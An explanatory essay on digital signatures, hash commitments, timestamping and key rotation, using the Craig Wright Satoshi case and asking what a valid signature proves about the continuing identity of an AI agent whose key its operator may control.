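# Public keys as proof of a continuing identity, and their limits for AI systems

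## What a digital signature shows about who is speaking

A digital signature is a value that a signer computes from a message and a secret number, called a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without learning the private key. Software makers sign updates so that computers can reject altered copies, and banks sign payment orders so that other banks know where the orders came from. Someone who publishes a public key today, under a real name, a pseudonym or no name, can also sign a statement years later, and anyone who kept the public key can check that the statement came from a holder of the private key.

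AI systems can use the same method, which doesn't require identity documents or a writing style that other systems can't imitate. But an AI system may lose its memory when a conversation ends, may run in many copies at once, and may depend on a company's computers to store its private key. Identifying the speaker from a valid signature then relies partly on mathematics and partly on how someone guards the key.

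### Key pairs, hashes and signatures

A signer first generates a key pair. The private key is a large random number that the signer keeps secret and uses to sign. The signer derives the public key from the private key and shares it so that others can check signatures. This derivation takes a fraction of a second, but no existing computer can recover the private key from the public one at the key sizes in use today. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, credit the idea to Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who proposed that each user publish one key and keep the other secret.

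Most schemes also use a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US federal standard for signatures, requires that it should be infeasible to find an input that produces a given hash, or to find two different inputs with the same hash. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible inputs than hashes. The difficulty of finding them also makes a hash usable as a commitment, a published value that fixes a text before its author reveals it.

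Because the signer computes the signature from a hash of the message, each signature is valid for only one text. A forger can cut a handwritten signature out of one letter and paste it under another, but a digital signature fails verification if someone moves it to a different text or changes even a comma in the original.

According to NIST, a failed check shows only that the signature does not verify for those data under that key. A damaged file, the wrong public key and an attempted forgery all give the same result.

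### A signature worked by hand

Claus Schnorr devised one of the simplest signature schemes, and small numbers are enough to show all of its steps. The arithmetic below is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. The powers of 2 are then 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, after which they repeat. The cycle has eleven numbers, so 2 has order 11. Adding 11 to an exponent therefore doesn't change the result, so the arithmetic on exponents is modulo 11.

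The signer picks the private key 7 and publishes 2^7 = 128 = 13 (mod 23) as the public key. To sign a message, the signer then does the following:

1. Pick a fresh secret number, the nonce, here 3, and compute r = 2^3 = 8.
2. Hash r together with the message. Let 5 stand in for the result.
3. Compute s = 3 + 5·7 = 38 = 5 (mod 11).

The signature is the pair r = 8, s = 5. A verifier who has the message, the signature and the public key 13 hashes r with the message, gets the same hash as the signer, 5, and tests whether 2^s equals r·13^5 (mod 23). (The hash equals s only by coincidence, because the numbers are small.) The left side is 2^5 = 32 = 9 (mod 23). On the right, 13^5 = 4 (mod 23), so the product is 8·4 = 32 = 9 (mod 23). The two sides are equal, so the signature is valid.

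The two sides agree because 13 is 2^7. The right side is therefore 2^3 multiplied by 2^(7·5), which is 2^38, and the signer made s by reducing 38 modulo 11. Only someone who knows both the 3 and the 7 can do that sum directly, yet the verifier learns neither. The nonce hides the 7. If the signer left it out and sent 5·7 = 2 (mod 11), anyone could divide by 5 and recover the 7. The signer also needs a new nonce for each message, because using the same one twice reveals the private key.

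If someone alters the message and the hash becomes 6, the right side becomes 8·13^6 = 8·6 = 48 = 2 (mod 23). The left side is still 9, so the check fails.

A forger who doesn't know the private key, 7, might try to work backwards. If the hash were certain to be 5, the forger could choose s = 4 and solve for r, which gives 16/4 = 4. The pair r = 4, s = 4 would pass because 2^4 = 16 and 4·13^5 = 4·4 = 16. The scheme guards against this by including r in the hash, so the forger must choose r before learning the hash, and changing r changes the hash. With only eleven possible hashes, the trick still works about one time in eleven. Anyone can also find the private key by trying ten exponents, so this small scheme illustrates how signatures work but provides no security.

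Real schemes use the same steps, but with too many possible secrets for anyone to try them all. *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)* (Josefsson and Liusvaara, 2017) specifies Ed25519, a widely used variant of Schnorr's scheme. An Ed25519 private key is 256 random bits. Points on an elliptic curve replace the powers of 2, and a prime slightly larger than 2^252 replaces 11, but s is still the nonce plus the hash times the secret. The signer also includes the public key in the hash and computes the nonce from secret material and the message, so the signer needs no fresh random number. Josefsson and Liusvaara put the security of Ed25519 at around 128 bits, which means that the best known attack on an ordinary computer takes roughly 2^128 steps. The public key is 32 bytes, or 64 hexadecimal characters, and fits on one line at the foot of a web page. A signature is 64 bytes.

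### What unforgeability promises

Unforgeability means that nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many others. Goldwasser and colleagues defined this precisely. In their definition, an attacker can ask the real signer to sign any messages, choosing each one after studying the earlier signatures. A scheme is secure if an attacker with a feasible amount of computing power still has only a negligible chance of forging a signature on even one new message.

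A signer who signs almost anything on request is realistic, since a notary public must sign more or less arbitrary documents on demand. An AI system that signs text for strangers is in much the same position, and so is anyone who signs in public for years and leaves attackers a growing collection of signed messages to study.

The definition is also strict about what counts as a success for the enemy. Goldwasser and colleagues list four kinds, from most to least serious: computing the private key, being able to sign any message, being able to sign one message picked in advance, and being able to sign at least one message, which may be nonsense. A secure scheme prevents even the last. They had reason to be strict, because several earlier proposals had failed at least one of these tests. In the original form of RSA, another signature scheme, the signature on a product of two numbers is the product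 of their signatures, so an enemy who gets the two factors signed can sign the product without the key.

In Goldwasser and colleagues' definition, the word "new" excludes the case in which someone obtains a genuine signature and shows it again. Doing this takes no skill and doesn't break the scheme, but it can fool a careless verifier. The English case COPA v Wright, a dispute over whether Craig Wright was the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin, addressed this problem. The section of the judgment headed *Security of Digital Signatures* explains that a person who must prove control of a private key has to sign a new message, because anyone who received an old one could copy it and present it as proof of ownership. Verifiers usually make sure the message is new by choosing a fresh value, called a challenge, for the person to sign.

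The security of a signature also depends on a mathematical assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues proved their scheme secure on the assumption that factoring large numbers is hard, and Ed25519 depends on a comparable assumption about elliptic curves. As Josefsson and Liusvaara acknowledge, a sufficiently large quantum computer would break Ed25519. Its owner could compute the private key from the public key alone, and a key that proves a continuing identity has to stay public for years. In its 2023 standard, NIST likewise does not expect the approved algorithms to withstand a large quantum computer, and it leaves resistant ones to later publications. Someone who publishes a key now and expects to rely on it in twenty years has good reason to use a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, perhaps alongside Ed25519.

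Unforgeability applies only to people who lack the private key. A thief who copies the key can make signatures that are indistinguishable from the owner's.

### An agent that publishes a key

Applying this to AI systems requires a few terms. A model is a trained network, and its weights, the numbers it learned in training, determine its behaviour. An instance is one run of a model with its own context, the text it is working from. A company can run thousands of instances of one model at once. A session is one continuous interaction. When it ends, the model keeps nothing unless something outside it stores a record. This is usually done by the harness, the software that feeds the model text, runs its tools and stores its memory. The operator is the person or company that runs the system and controls its machines. People often treat such a system as one persistent agent because its identity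 record, memory and code carry over between sessions, even if the operator replaces the model.

Suppose an agent of this kind writes a forecast in its first session, uses one of its tools to generate an Ed25519 key pair, and posts the forecast on a public website with the public key. Forty sessions later, an agent posts a signed statement that it wrote the forecast, and the signature is valid under the published key.

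The instance that makes the later statement has no memory of writing the forecast. Anything it knows about the first session comes from notes that the harness stored and fed back to it. The private key is not in the model's weights either, because a session does not change them. Usually, the harness saved the key to a file on the operator's machine.

### From a valid signature to the same party

A reader who accepts the agent's claim on the strength of the signature is making an inference in four steps:

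1. The signature on the new statement is valid under the published public key.
2. So a key holder made it.
3. So the same key was in use at both times, when the forecast appeared and when the agent made its claim.
4. So the same party is speaking now as spoke then.

The first step is a calculation that anyone can repeat. The second follows from unforgeability, provided that the message is new and the underlying assumption holds. Here, "key holder" means whoever or whatever can cause the private key to sign, whether or not it can read the key. NIST instead refers to the key pair's owner, the entity with authority to use the private key. In a well-run organisation, the key holder and the owner are the same. But a valid signature is evidence only of the ability to use the key, and a thief, or an operator acting without the agent's involvement, also has that ability.

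That is as far as the mathematics goes. It supplies neither a date nor a name.

The third step needs a date at both ends. A signer can type any date into a message, and Barker (2009) points out in *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness* that a signing time inside the message gives no assurance unless there is reason to trust it. Evidence that the forecast and the key were public at the time of the first session has to come from elsewhere, such as an archive that the agent and its operator cannot edit. The public key need not be secret, but NIST says its integrity must be maintained. If the website's operator can quietly replace the key under an old post, it can attribute the post to whoever holds the new key.

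A less obvious gap in the third step is that publishing a public key does not show that the publisher holds the private key, because anyone can copy someone else's public key. NIST warns of people who attach their own identity to another party's key and then claim that party's messages. The agent's forecast is open to the reverse mistake. If its author had posted a stranger's public key beneath it, the stranger could later sign a claim to the forecast and pass the check without having written it. A signature on the forecast itself, made at the time of posting, closes most of this gap because it shows that a holder of the private key endorsed that text.

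In one respect, the agent has less to prove than signers usually do. NIST observes that anyone with a working key pair can sign a message and say that the signatory was the President of the United States. To rule that out, a verifier needs evidence tying the key to a person, typically a certificate from an authority that has checked the person's identity. The agent claims only to have written an earlier post. The post and the key appeared together, so no authority has to confirm a legal name. The reader does need to know whether the key is still under the same control.

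The fourth step depends on that, and it requires two premises about control of the private key. Control must be exclusive, so that only one party could have used the key at the time of each signature. It must also be continuous, so that the party with control at the first signature still has it at the second. Neither is enough alone. If the agent's operator sells the whole system to another company and deletes its own copy of the key, the key has only one controller at every moment, but that controller changes. If the agent and its operator can both use the key throughout all forty sessions, the agent's control is continuous, but the operator may have made a given signature.

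The standards literature treats exclusivity as a matter of how people create and store keys. *Recommendation for Obtaining Assurances for Digital Signature Applications* (Barker, 2006) describes five arrangements. In two, only the owner ever knows the private key. In the other three, which Barker calls less desirable, a trusted third party generates the key or receives a copy, and everyone who relies on the signatures must in effect agree to ignore that this party could also sign. An agent whose operator can read the key file is in a similar position, but its readers may never have agreed to trust the operator.

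Barker models how confidence that an owner possesses a private key declines over time. Once the owner has demonstrated possession, a relying party may be highly confident of it for a period before and after the demonstration. Confidence then falls to low over a further period. The relying party chooses the lengths of these periods. Confidence declines because of possible mistakes by the owner, hardware faults, software errors and deliberate attacks. A new demonstration, such as a fresh signature, restores it.

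Theft of a key threatens a claim to be the same party as before more than loss or corruption does. An owner whose key is lost or corrupted can no longer sign, so no false claim results. A thief can sign as easily as the owner, so a fresh signature does not expose the theft. A verifier can ask for a new signature whenever it wants to check that a claimant still has the key, but to be confident that nobody else has it, the verifier needs evidence about where the key has been and who could reach it.

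Lawyers have encountered the same division in non-repudiation, the idea that a signer cannot later deny having signed. *The Myth of Non-Repudiation* (2012), published in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, discusses an internet technical standard that distinguishes two kinds. "Technical" non-repudiation is the assurance that the matching private key made the signature. "Legal" non-repudiation depends on how well one can establish who possessed or controlled that key. Technical non-repudiation corresponds to steps one and two above, and a court that had only that assurance would not yet know whom to hold to the contract.

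The fourth step is easier with a human signer, because once a court has established who controlled the key, there is seldom any doubt about whether the person who signed in March is the person who signed in October. The agent has no such continuity. NIST's definition of an entity covers signers like the agent, since it includes an individual, organisation, "device, or process", but it contains no rule for deciding when a process that has stopped and started again is still the same one. The forecast's readers would have to decide whether "the author" means the instance that wrote it, the model, or the persistent agent with its stored notes. Whichever they choose, if the operator can use the key file, readers can conclude from a valid signature and an honest archive only that the claim came from the agent, its operator, or somebody else who got hold of the key.

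## Publishing a commitment and claiming it later

An author who wants to claim a text years later has to prepare when publishing it. The author generates a key pair, signs a test message to check that it works, and stores a backup of the private key. The author then chooses what to publish and puts it somewhere that records a date nobody can change afterwards. When the author later claims the text, a verifier sends a challenge, the claimant signs it with the private key, and the verifier checks the key, the message, the date and the context. Checking the date and context matters as much as checking the key and message, because most ways of cheating leave every signature valid.

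### Hiding and binding

Scientists used commitments to claim discoveries long before computers existed. In 1610 Galileo looked at Saturn through a telescope and thought he saw three bodies. He wanted to keep observing without losing credit for the discovery, so he sent out a string of 37 jumbled letters, which soon reached the astronomer Johannes Kepler. Rearranged, the letters form a Latin sentence meaning "I have observed the highest planet to be triple". Robert Hooke did the same with his law of springs. In 1676 he printed the letters ceiiinosssttuv, and two years later revealed that they stood for "ut tensio, sic vis", Latin for "as the extension, so the force".

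An author opens a commitment by revealing the text and anything else readers need to check it. A good commitment is hiding, meaning that people who see it cannot work out the text, and binding, meaning that the author cannot later open it to a different text.

Anagrams are weak on both counts. Hooke's fourteen letters have about 1.2 billion arrangements, but a rival who already suspected the law could have checked it against the letters in a minute. Kepler accidentally exposed the weakness in binding when he rearranged Galileo's letters, using every one, into a different Latin sentence that greeted twin companions of Mars. If someone had then discovered two moons of Mars, Galileo could have claimed the discovery with the same string.

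An author can commit to a text by publishing its hash, and later open the commitment by revealing the text, which anyone can hash again to check. The commitment is binding because nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash. But it does not always hide the text. If the text is just "yes" or "no", a reader can hash both words and see which one matches. A day of the year takes at most 366 tries, and an ordinary laptop computes millions of hashes a second. The author cannot tell from the hash that readers have guessed the text, because it looks as random as any other.

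The remedy is a salt, a random value of perhaps 32 bytes that the author hashes together with the text. A reader testing a guess would then have to guess the salt too. The author must keep the salt secret until the opening, unlike the salts websites use when storing passwords, which need not be secret. The author must also not lose it, because nobody can open the commitment without it. The salt should also have a fixed length. Otherwise, an author who hashed a salt followed by "not guilty" could later claim that "not" was part of the salt and that the text was "guilty".

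### Choosing what to publish

The simplest option is to publish the public key beside the text, so that readers can check any later signature against it. An author can instead publish only a hash of the key. To claim the text later, the author supplies the key, and the verifier checks that its hash matches the published one. This gives some protection against a future quantum computer, which would have no key to attack until the author revealed it so that someone could check the first signature.

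A signed statement that covers both the text and the public key also guards against the mistake of posting a stranger's key.

An author who doesn't want anyone to read a statement yet, such as a forecaster whose prediction might influence the outcome, can publish a salted hash of it. The statement should include the author's public key. Otherwise, a copyist could republish the hash under another name, wait for the author to reveal the text and salt, and then present both as proof of authorship. Including the key prevents this because the revealed text identifies the key it belongs to, and the copyist can't produce a valid signature for that key.

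Neither hiding nor binding prevents an author from making many commitments and opening only one. Suppose a forecaster chooses ten yes-or-no questions about future events, which have 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of answers. The forecaster commits to every set, each with its own salt, waits for the events, and opens the commitment to the correct set. The hash matches, the date is genuine and all ten answers are correct, which someone guessing at random would manage one time in 1,024. The only sign of the trick is the 1,023 commitments that the forecaster never opens. A forecaster who commits to only 100 different sets, chosen at random, still has about a one in ten chance of including the correct one.

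A verifier therefore needs to know how many commitments the author made. An honest forecaster can make this easy by stating the number in advance, signing them all with one key and promising to open every one on a fixed day, right or wrong. A dishonest one could spread 1,024 commitments over 1,024 pseudonyms, so that each appears to have made only one forecast. So a perfect result from a name nobody had heard of before the events is weak evidence, much weaker than a complete record under a name people were already following.

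### Fixing the date

A person can prove when a document existed by leaving a copy with a trusted keeper, but the keeper can read it, has to store it for years, and might agree to change the date. Haber and Stornetta (1991) proposed ways to avoid all three problems. They wanted to date the data itself, whatever medium held it, without revealing its contents or requiring a timestamping service to keep records.

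In one of Haber and Stornetta's schemes, the author sends the service only a hash of the document. The service returns a signed certificate that contains this hash, the time and a second hash that links it to the previous certificate. Each certificate therefore depends on all the earlier ones. To insert a document with last March's date, a forger would have to change every certificate since then, and strangers hold many of those. Haber and Stornetta claimed that backdating would be infeasible even if the service helped. Mike Just later demonstrated a collusion attack on the scheme in *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* and concluded that a protocol can fail even when its underlying algorithms are secure.

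Publishing the links widely makes collusion harder. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) showed how to do this efficiently with a tree of hashes. The service hashes the documents' hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value, the root, remains. To recompute the root and show that a document was included, an author needs only three other hashes if there are eight documents, and twenty if there are a million. The service can therefore cover a week's documents by printing one line in a newspaper, and a forger would then have to alter the copies in libraries. Haber and Stornetta's company, Surety, printed its line in the New York Times.

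Bayer, Haber and Stornetta also explained that to show a document existed before some moment, its author has to cause an observable event that depends on it, such as the printing of a root. To show that it was made after some moment, the author has to include something nobody could have predicted. For example, the first block of Bitcoin's ledger contains a headline from The Times of 3 January 2009, so nobody could have made the block before the newspaper chose that headline.

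Public logs on the internet now serve much of the same purpose as the newspaper. A log operator adds entries to a hash tree, signs each new root, and can prove to anyone that an entry is in the tree and that the new tree contains everything in the old one. A dishonest operator could still show different trees to different people, so observers need to compare the roots they receive. Bitcoin's ledger can also hold a hash, with a date accurate to within a few hours. Its creator had this use in mind. *COPA v Wright Judgment* (Mellor, 2024) quotes an August 2008 email in which the creator described the new system's main addition as support for a distributed timestamp server.

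Hash trees also make the forecaster's trick harder to spot. A forecaster can put all 1,024 sets of answers into one tree, publish only the root and later reveal the right set with ten neighbouring hashes. Anyone counting published commitments would find just one. A verifier can prevent this by requiring in advance that the author open a commitment with one salt and one complete text, and nothing else.

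Without such a record, a verifier can't rule out that a key was backdated. Key-generation software usually takes the creation date from the computer's clock, so someone who sets the clock back to 2008 gets a key that appears to date from 2008. Its signatures are valid, and the date inside the key file matches the claimed one, but no log, newspaper or stranger's archive from that time contains any trace of the key. A verifier should therefore treat a key as no older than its first appearance in a record the claimant doesn't control.

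### Answering the challenge

To make the claim, the claimant signs a challenge, which is a long random value chosen by the verifier. This prevents a replay, in which someone reuses an old signature. If the claim is addressed to the public rather than a single verifier, the claimant can instead sign an unpredictable public value, such as the latest block in Bitcoin's ledger.

A fresh challenge doesn't stop a relay attack. Suppose Mallory falsely claims to have written a forecast, and Vera sends him a challenge to sign. Mallory contacts the real author under a pretext, such as offering to pay to reprint the forecast, and asks the author to prove authorship by signing the same challenge. He forwards the signature to Vera, who sees that her fresh challenge has a valid signature from the right key. An AI agent that signs whatever strangers send it would be easy to exploit this way.

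The author can protect against relays by never signing a bare challenge. The signed text should name the verifier, the purpose, the forecast and the claimant's account, and end with the random value. The author would then notice if a text addressed to Vera named Mallory's account, and Vera would notice if a signed text was addressed to someone else. No wording can stop an author who is willing to help Mallory, because Vera's test only detects whether the key holder took part.

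Vera then has four things to check on her own computer, with software that she obtained herself:

1. The key. She takes the public key from the dated record and ignores any copy that the claimant sends.
2. The message. She hashes the full text herself and confirms that it contains her challenge.
3. The date. She confirms that the original text and key appeared together in a record that the claimant could not have edited.
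4. The context. She reads who the message is addressed to and what it claims, and looks for other commitments that the author may have left unopened.

### Craig Wright's claim to be Satoshi Nakamoto

In 2016 several experienced people accepted a claim without making these checks. Bitcoin's creator, using the name Satoshi Nakamoto, published a paper describing the system in October 2008 and started its ledger, the blockchain, in January 2009. In the first payment, Satoshi sent ten bitcoins from block 9 to Hal Finney, another programmer. That payment linked the key for block 9 to Satoshi, and the full public key has been visible in the blockchain ever since. Satoshi handed over the project in 2011, leaving behind a public key with a date that nobody could alter. The key was an excellent commitment, though Satoshi may not have intended it as one.

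Craig Wright, an Australian who had moved to Britain in 2015, said that he was Satoshi and that he still had early private keys. In March and April 2016 he gave private demonstrations to the writer Andrew O'Hagan, to two prominent figures in Bitcoin, Jon Matonis and Gavin Andresen, and to journalists from the BBC, the Economist and GQ. Wright said that for Matonis and the journalists he made the signatures on his own laptop and checked them on a simulated second computer running on the same laptop. Sarah Meiklejohn, a professor who gave expert evidence against him, explained that he could easily have faked this with one short program that printed a random string when told to sign and another that printed "true" when told to verify.

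Andresen was more careful and brought a new, sealed USB stick, expecting to take signatures away on it and verify them on his own laptop. Wright refused. After 15 or 20 minutes of discussion, an assistant bought a new laptop. Andresen recalled that Wright installed the software on it, including Electrum, the program that would check the signature. Andresen did not compare the program's hash with that of a trusted copy. The message was "Gavin's favourite number is 11 – CSW", and the first check failed because Andresen had left off Wright's initials. He had flown overnight from Boston, and Mellor estimated that by the end he had slept for three or four hours out of 29.

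A false copy of Electrum, malicious software on the laptop or a tampered internet connection could each have faked a successful verification. Meiklejohn testified that she could think of "literally hundreds of people" able to compromise the router in minutes. A rigged program could even have been written to report a valid signature when it detected the initials, though nobody proved that this happened. Andresen was convinced at the time but later wrote, "We may now never know for certain if I was tricked somehow."

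The public proof appeared on Wright's blog on 2 May 2016, in a post titled "Jean-Paul Sartre, signing and significance". The post described at length how to check a signature on a passage by Sartre, and it included a genuine signature from the block 9 key. Within hours, readers had found the same signature in the blockchain. Satoshi had made it in 2009 to authorise the payment to Finney, and anyone could have copied it since then.

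Such a copy can look convincing because verification software checks a signature against the hash of a message. If someone supplies an old signature with its original hash and claims that the hash comes from a new text, the signature passes the check. A reader who hashes the new text will get a different hash, which the signature doesn't match. The signature in Wright's post therefore showed that Satoshi had held the key in 2009, which nobody disputed, and gave no evidence about who held it in 2016.

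Wright's supporters pressed him for better proof. On 3 May a post in his name promised to transfer bitcoins from an early block, and Rory Cellan-Jones of the BBC sent a small sum to the address from the Finney payment so that Wright could send it back. Andresen did the same. Neither got his money back, and on 6 May a post on Wright's blog said that he did "not have the courage" to publish proof. He later said that he had destroyed the keys after these events. In one account he threw a hard drive, and in another he hit one with a hammer and stamped on a USB stick.

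The Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA), an industry group, asked the English High Court to declare that Wright was not Satoshi, and the case came to trial in February 2024. The experts on both sides agreed that a sound test would have been for Wright to sign a message with the block 9 key and put it on a clean USB stick, and for Andresen to check it on his own laptop. Wright's own expert, ZeMing Gao, had staked his reputation on Wright being Satoshi. He accepted that the verifier only has to choose a new message and check the signature on his own computer, which need not be online (judgment, section headed *Mr ZeMing Gao*). The test would have taken minutes and carried no risk to the private key.

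Wright's lawyers argued that COPA had no right to suggest that he had rigged the sessions, because it had never formally accused him of doing so. Mellor answered that COPA did not have to prove any particular trick, since Wright was the one relying on the sessions to show that he had the keys. Anyone judging such a claim can take the same position. A test that would have been easy to fake provides little support, even if no one can say how, or whether, the claimant faked it.

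A genuine author can lose a key, so the missing signature did not settle the case by itself. But Wright said that he still had the keys in May 2016, when his associates were begging him to use one, and Mellor inferred that he had never had them. Mellor also relied on much other evidence. He found that Wright had forged documents on a large scale, and observed that the real Satoshi would have had no need to backdate files or alter a computer's clock. Wright was also wrong about things that Satoshi would have known. He said that b-money, an earlier proposal for digital cash, had profoundly influenced him, but in emails that stayed private until the case, Satoshi told the cryptographer Adam Back that he hadn't known of the b-money page. Wright also said that Back had been dismissive of Bitcoin, but Back's reply to Satoshi was friendly.

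Questions about private correspondence can help a verifier when no key is available, but each question stops being useful once its answer is public. A verifier can, by contrast, send a key holder a new challenge as often as necessary.

Mellor announced his decision as soon as the arguments ended in March 2024 and gave his reasons in May. He declared that Wright did not write the Bitcoin paper, did not use the name Satoshi Nakamoto between 2008 and 2011, did not create the Bitcoin system and did not write the first versions of its software. A valid signature would have been strong evidence for Wright, but it would not have proved him right on all four points. Mellor thought it likely that several people had contributed to Bitcoin, and any of them might have held the key.

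Wright kept litigating in defiance of the court's orders. He missed his contempt hearing, having emailed the judge's clerk 51 minutes before it was due to start to say he would not attend, according to the High Court's *COPA v Wright Approved Judgment on Liability for Contempt* (2024). NIPC Law's *Contempt of Court* (2024) reports that Mellor sentenced him to twelve months in prison, suspended for two years.

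### Trusting the first key

Everyone in the Wright case agreed on which key to test. But a verifier often has to decide first whether a public key belongs to the right person, and there are three common ways to do this.

The least demanding method is trust on first use. The verifier's software accepts the first key it sees for someone, stores it, and warns if a different one appears later. SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, usually works this way, as do messaging apps. Häring, Grohs and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Johnny be a whistleblower?* that the apps by default trust the first keys the provider hands out. An attacker who substitutes a key at that moment triggers no warning. The risk is smaller for a pseudonymous author whose first key is in a dated public record, because readers have no earlier identity to match the key against and can all compare their copies.

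In a web of trust, which the encryption program PGP made popular in the 1990s, users vouch for each other. Alice checks Bob's key in person and signs a statement that it is his. Carol has never met Bob, but she has checked Alice's key and trusts Alice to be careful, so she accepts Bob's key too. With each extra link, Carol has to rely on the care of someone she knows less well, and invented people can vouch for one another as easily as real ones.

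Certificate authorities concentrate this work in a few organisations. Browsers come with a list of authorities, each of which checks that an applicant controls a website's name and then signs a certificate linking that name to a key. This spares users any effort, but a single bad authority can endanger all of them. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google's sites, and somebody used one to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Chrome and Safari now require authorities to enter their certificates in public logs, where a website's owner can look for certificates it never requested.

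However a user gets the key, they can compare it with the owner's copy through a separate channel, for example by reading it aloud in person. Researchers have repeatedly tested whether people do this.

In *When SIGNAL hits the Fan*, Schröder, Huber and colleagues (2016) gave 28 computer science students a phone with the messaging app Signal and asked them to chat with a partner called Bob. Partway through, the researchers began to intercept the conversation, so Signal displayed a warning that Bob's key had changed. The researchers asked the students to verify Bob's identity and told them that they could invite him into the room. Only seven students compared the keys correctly, and three of them thought the mismatch was just a malfunction in the app. Eight never found the screen that showed the keys. Thirteen wrongly believed that they had verified Bob, six of them because they had accepted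 the new key when the warning appeared.

Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Is that you, Alice?*, tested how much instruction helps people check keys. They recruited 36 pairs of people who knew each other and had each pair use WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger to pass on a credit card number. Twelve pairs were told only to make sure that they were talking to their friend and that nobody else could read the messages. These pairs completed the key check in 14% of attempts, and mostly relied on recognising a voice or face, or on asking questions that only the friend could answer. The other 24 pairs first read six slides explaining that they needed to compare keys, but not how to do it. Their success rate was 79%, ranging from 63% with Messenger to 96% with Viber, which shows the key during a phone call. Across the apps, the pairs took an average of 3.2 minutes to find the check and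 another 7.8 minutes to finish it.

The 79% probably overstates how safe the participants were. Vaziripour and colleagues counted any comparison as a success, but ten of the 24 pairs using Messenger and seven pairs using WhatsApp sent the key as a text message inside the app they were supposed to be checking. An attacker who controls that conversation could replace the key in transit. The researchers also staged no attack, so participants never had to notice a mismatch. USENIX's *Errata Slip* (2017) later withdrew a reported difference between the apps in how long people took to find the check, but left the success rates unchanged.

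Better design can get people to the screen where they check keys, but they may still miss an attack. *Action Needed! Helping Users Find and Complete the Authentication Ceremony in Signal* describes how Vaziripour's group later modified Signal for this purpose, and Häring and colleagues report that the group led 90% of participants to the check. In their own study, Häring and colleagues asked 18 people to play whistleblowers contacting journalists under an authoritarian government. Some of the "journalists" were impostors. Participants could compare keys or use a newer method called SOAP, in which the journalist logs in to an existing account, such as one at Microsoft, and the account provider signs a salted hash of the code that identifies the chat. The whistleblower then has to recognise an account name instead of comparing a long number. One participant missed an attack because of the new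 method, and another six missed one for other reasons, although the scenario gave them good reason to be careful.

A scheme for signed claims should therefore not rely on readers to compare 64 characters by eye. A program can fetch the key from the dated record and stop unless it matches exactly, but people still have to decide which record to trust.

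## Replacing a key that is lost, stolen or handed over

A program that accepts only the key in the dated record will also reject the genuine author if the author has changed keys since then. The author is likely to change keys over twenty years, because disks fail, thieves steal laptops and signature schemes become obsolete. The author therefore needs a way to show which new key continues the old identity, and readers need a way to check that the author, not a thief, made the change.

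### Signing the new key with the old one

In the simplest method, the author generates a new key pair, writes a message naming the new public key as the successor, and signs it with both private keys. The old key's signature links the new key to the existing identity, and the new key's signature shows that the author holds it. Readers can then follow a chain of such messages from the key they know to the latest one. Every message in the chain has to remain available. Booij, Verburgh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Get Rich or Keep Tryin’*, a study of sellers on illegal online markets, that the proof becomes useless once the page carrying the message disappears.

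This method doesn't help an author who has lost the old private key. It is harmful after a theft, because the author and the thief can each sign a valid message naming a successor. Readers can't reliably use dates to decide between them, since accepting the earliest message lets a thief win by acting before the author notices the theft, and accepting the latest lets whoever posted last win. The author could keep a separate master key for signing replacements, but theft of the master key would create the same problem.

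### Revoking a key

A revocation statement is a signed message that a key is no longer valid. PGP users often sign one when they create a key and store it apart from the private key, so that they can still publish it if they lose the key. Preparing the statement takes almost no effort, but anyone who finds it can publish it and end the identity. Readers who never see it will keep accepting the key. The statement also doesn't establish a successor key, so the author needs another way to continue the identity.

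Authors can also misuse revocation. In *timestamps and signatures*, Martinson (1993) quotes another contributor to a cryptography mailing list, who observed that he could always disown a signature by claiming that his key had been stolen. He could even leak the key on purpose. Readers should therefore count a revocation only from the day it appears in a dated record. This prevents an author from disowning an embarrassing old statement, but it also means that anything a thief signed before that day still counts as the author's.

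### Committing to the next key

An author can stop a thief from naming a successor by choosing the successor before any theft. This is pre-rotation, the central idea of KERI, an identity protocol that Smith (2019) introduced in *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI) Design*. With one key in use at a time, the rules in Trust over IP's *KERI specification* (2026) work as follows:

1. The author generates two key pairs, A and B, and publishes A's public key with a hash of B's public key, signed with A. B's private key goes into offline storage.
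2. The author signs ordinary statements with A.
3. To replace A, the author generates a third pair, C, and publishes B's public key with a hash of C's, signed with B.
4. A verifier hashes B's public key, confirms that it matches the hash from the first step, and checks the signature. From then on, the verifier accepts new statements signed with B instead of A.

A thief who copies A can forge statements but can't replace the key, because that requires B's signature and the hash doesn't reveal even B's public key. An author who loses A can still use B to replace it. B is also easier to protect, since it can stay in a safe while A is on a computer used for signing every day.

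The main drawback is that everything now depends on B. If the author loses it, A can never be replaced, and if a thief copies it, the thief can take over the identity for good. A bank can reset a customer's lost password on its own authority, but no one has that power in KERI. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, acknowledges that an identity cannot be recovered once someone has captured all the keys at its root.

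Pre-rotation also needs a record of which change came first. A thief who steals B years later, after the author has replaced it with C, could write a rival history in which the thief's own key replaced B. Verifiers who saw the original change will ignore the rival one. Later verifiers rely on witnesses, which are servers the author has chosen to keep copies of each change. Under Smith's rule, a witness signs the first valid version it receives and never signs a conflicting one.

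### Sharing control

The author can also name three trustees at the start and let any two of them approve a replacement. One trustee can then lose a key without harm, and a thief has to steal two. If a thief has an independent 5% chance of getting each key, the chance of getting at least two is about 0.7%. But the chances aren't independent if all three trustees store their keys with the same company.

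KERI supports such thresholds, and the keys can have different weights. In one of Trust over IP's examples, three main keys count for a half each and two reserve keys for a quarter each, and the signatures must add up to at least one. Any two main keys are enough, as is one main key with both reserves. Smith's design also lets an organisation require its approval for each change to a subordinate identity's keys. A thief who takes all the subordinate's keys still can't replace them without that approval, and the organisation can help the subordinate recover.

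Trustees must be reachable years later and able to recognise the author, since an impostor may ask them for help. If enough of them work together, they can also take over the identity. Some authors instead split a backup of the private key into shares, so that any two trustees can rebuild it. This helps if the key is lost, but not if it is stolen, because the trustees would only rebuild the key that the thief already has.

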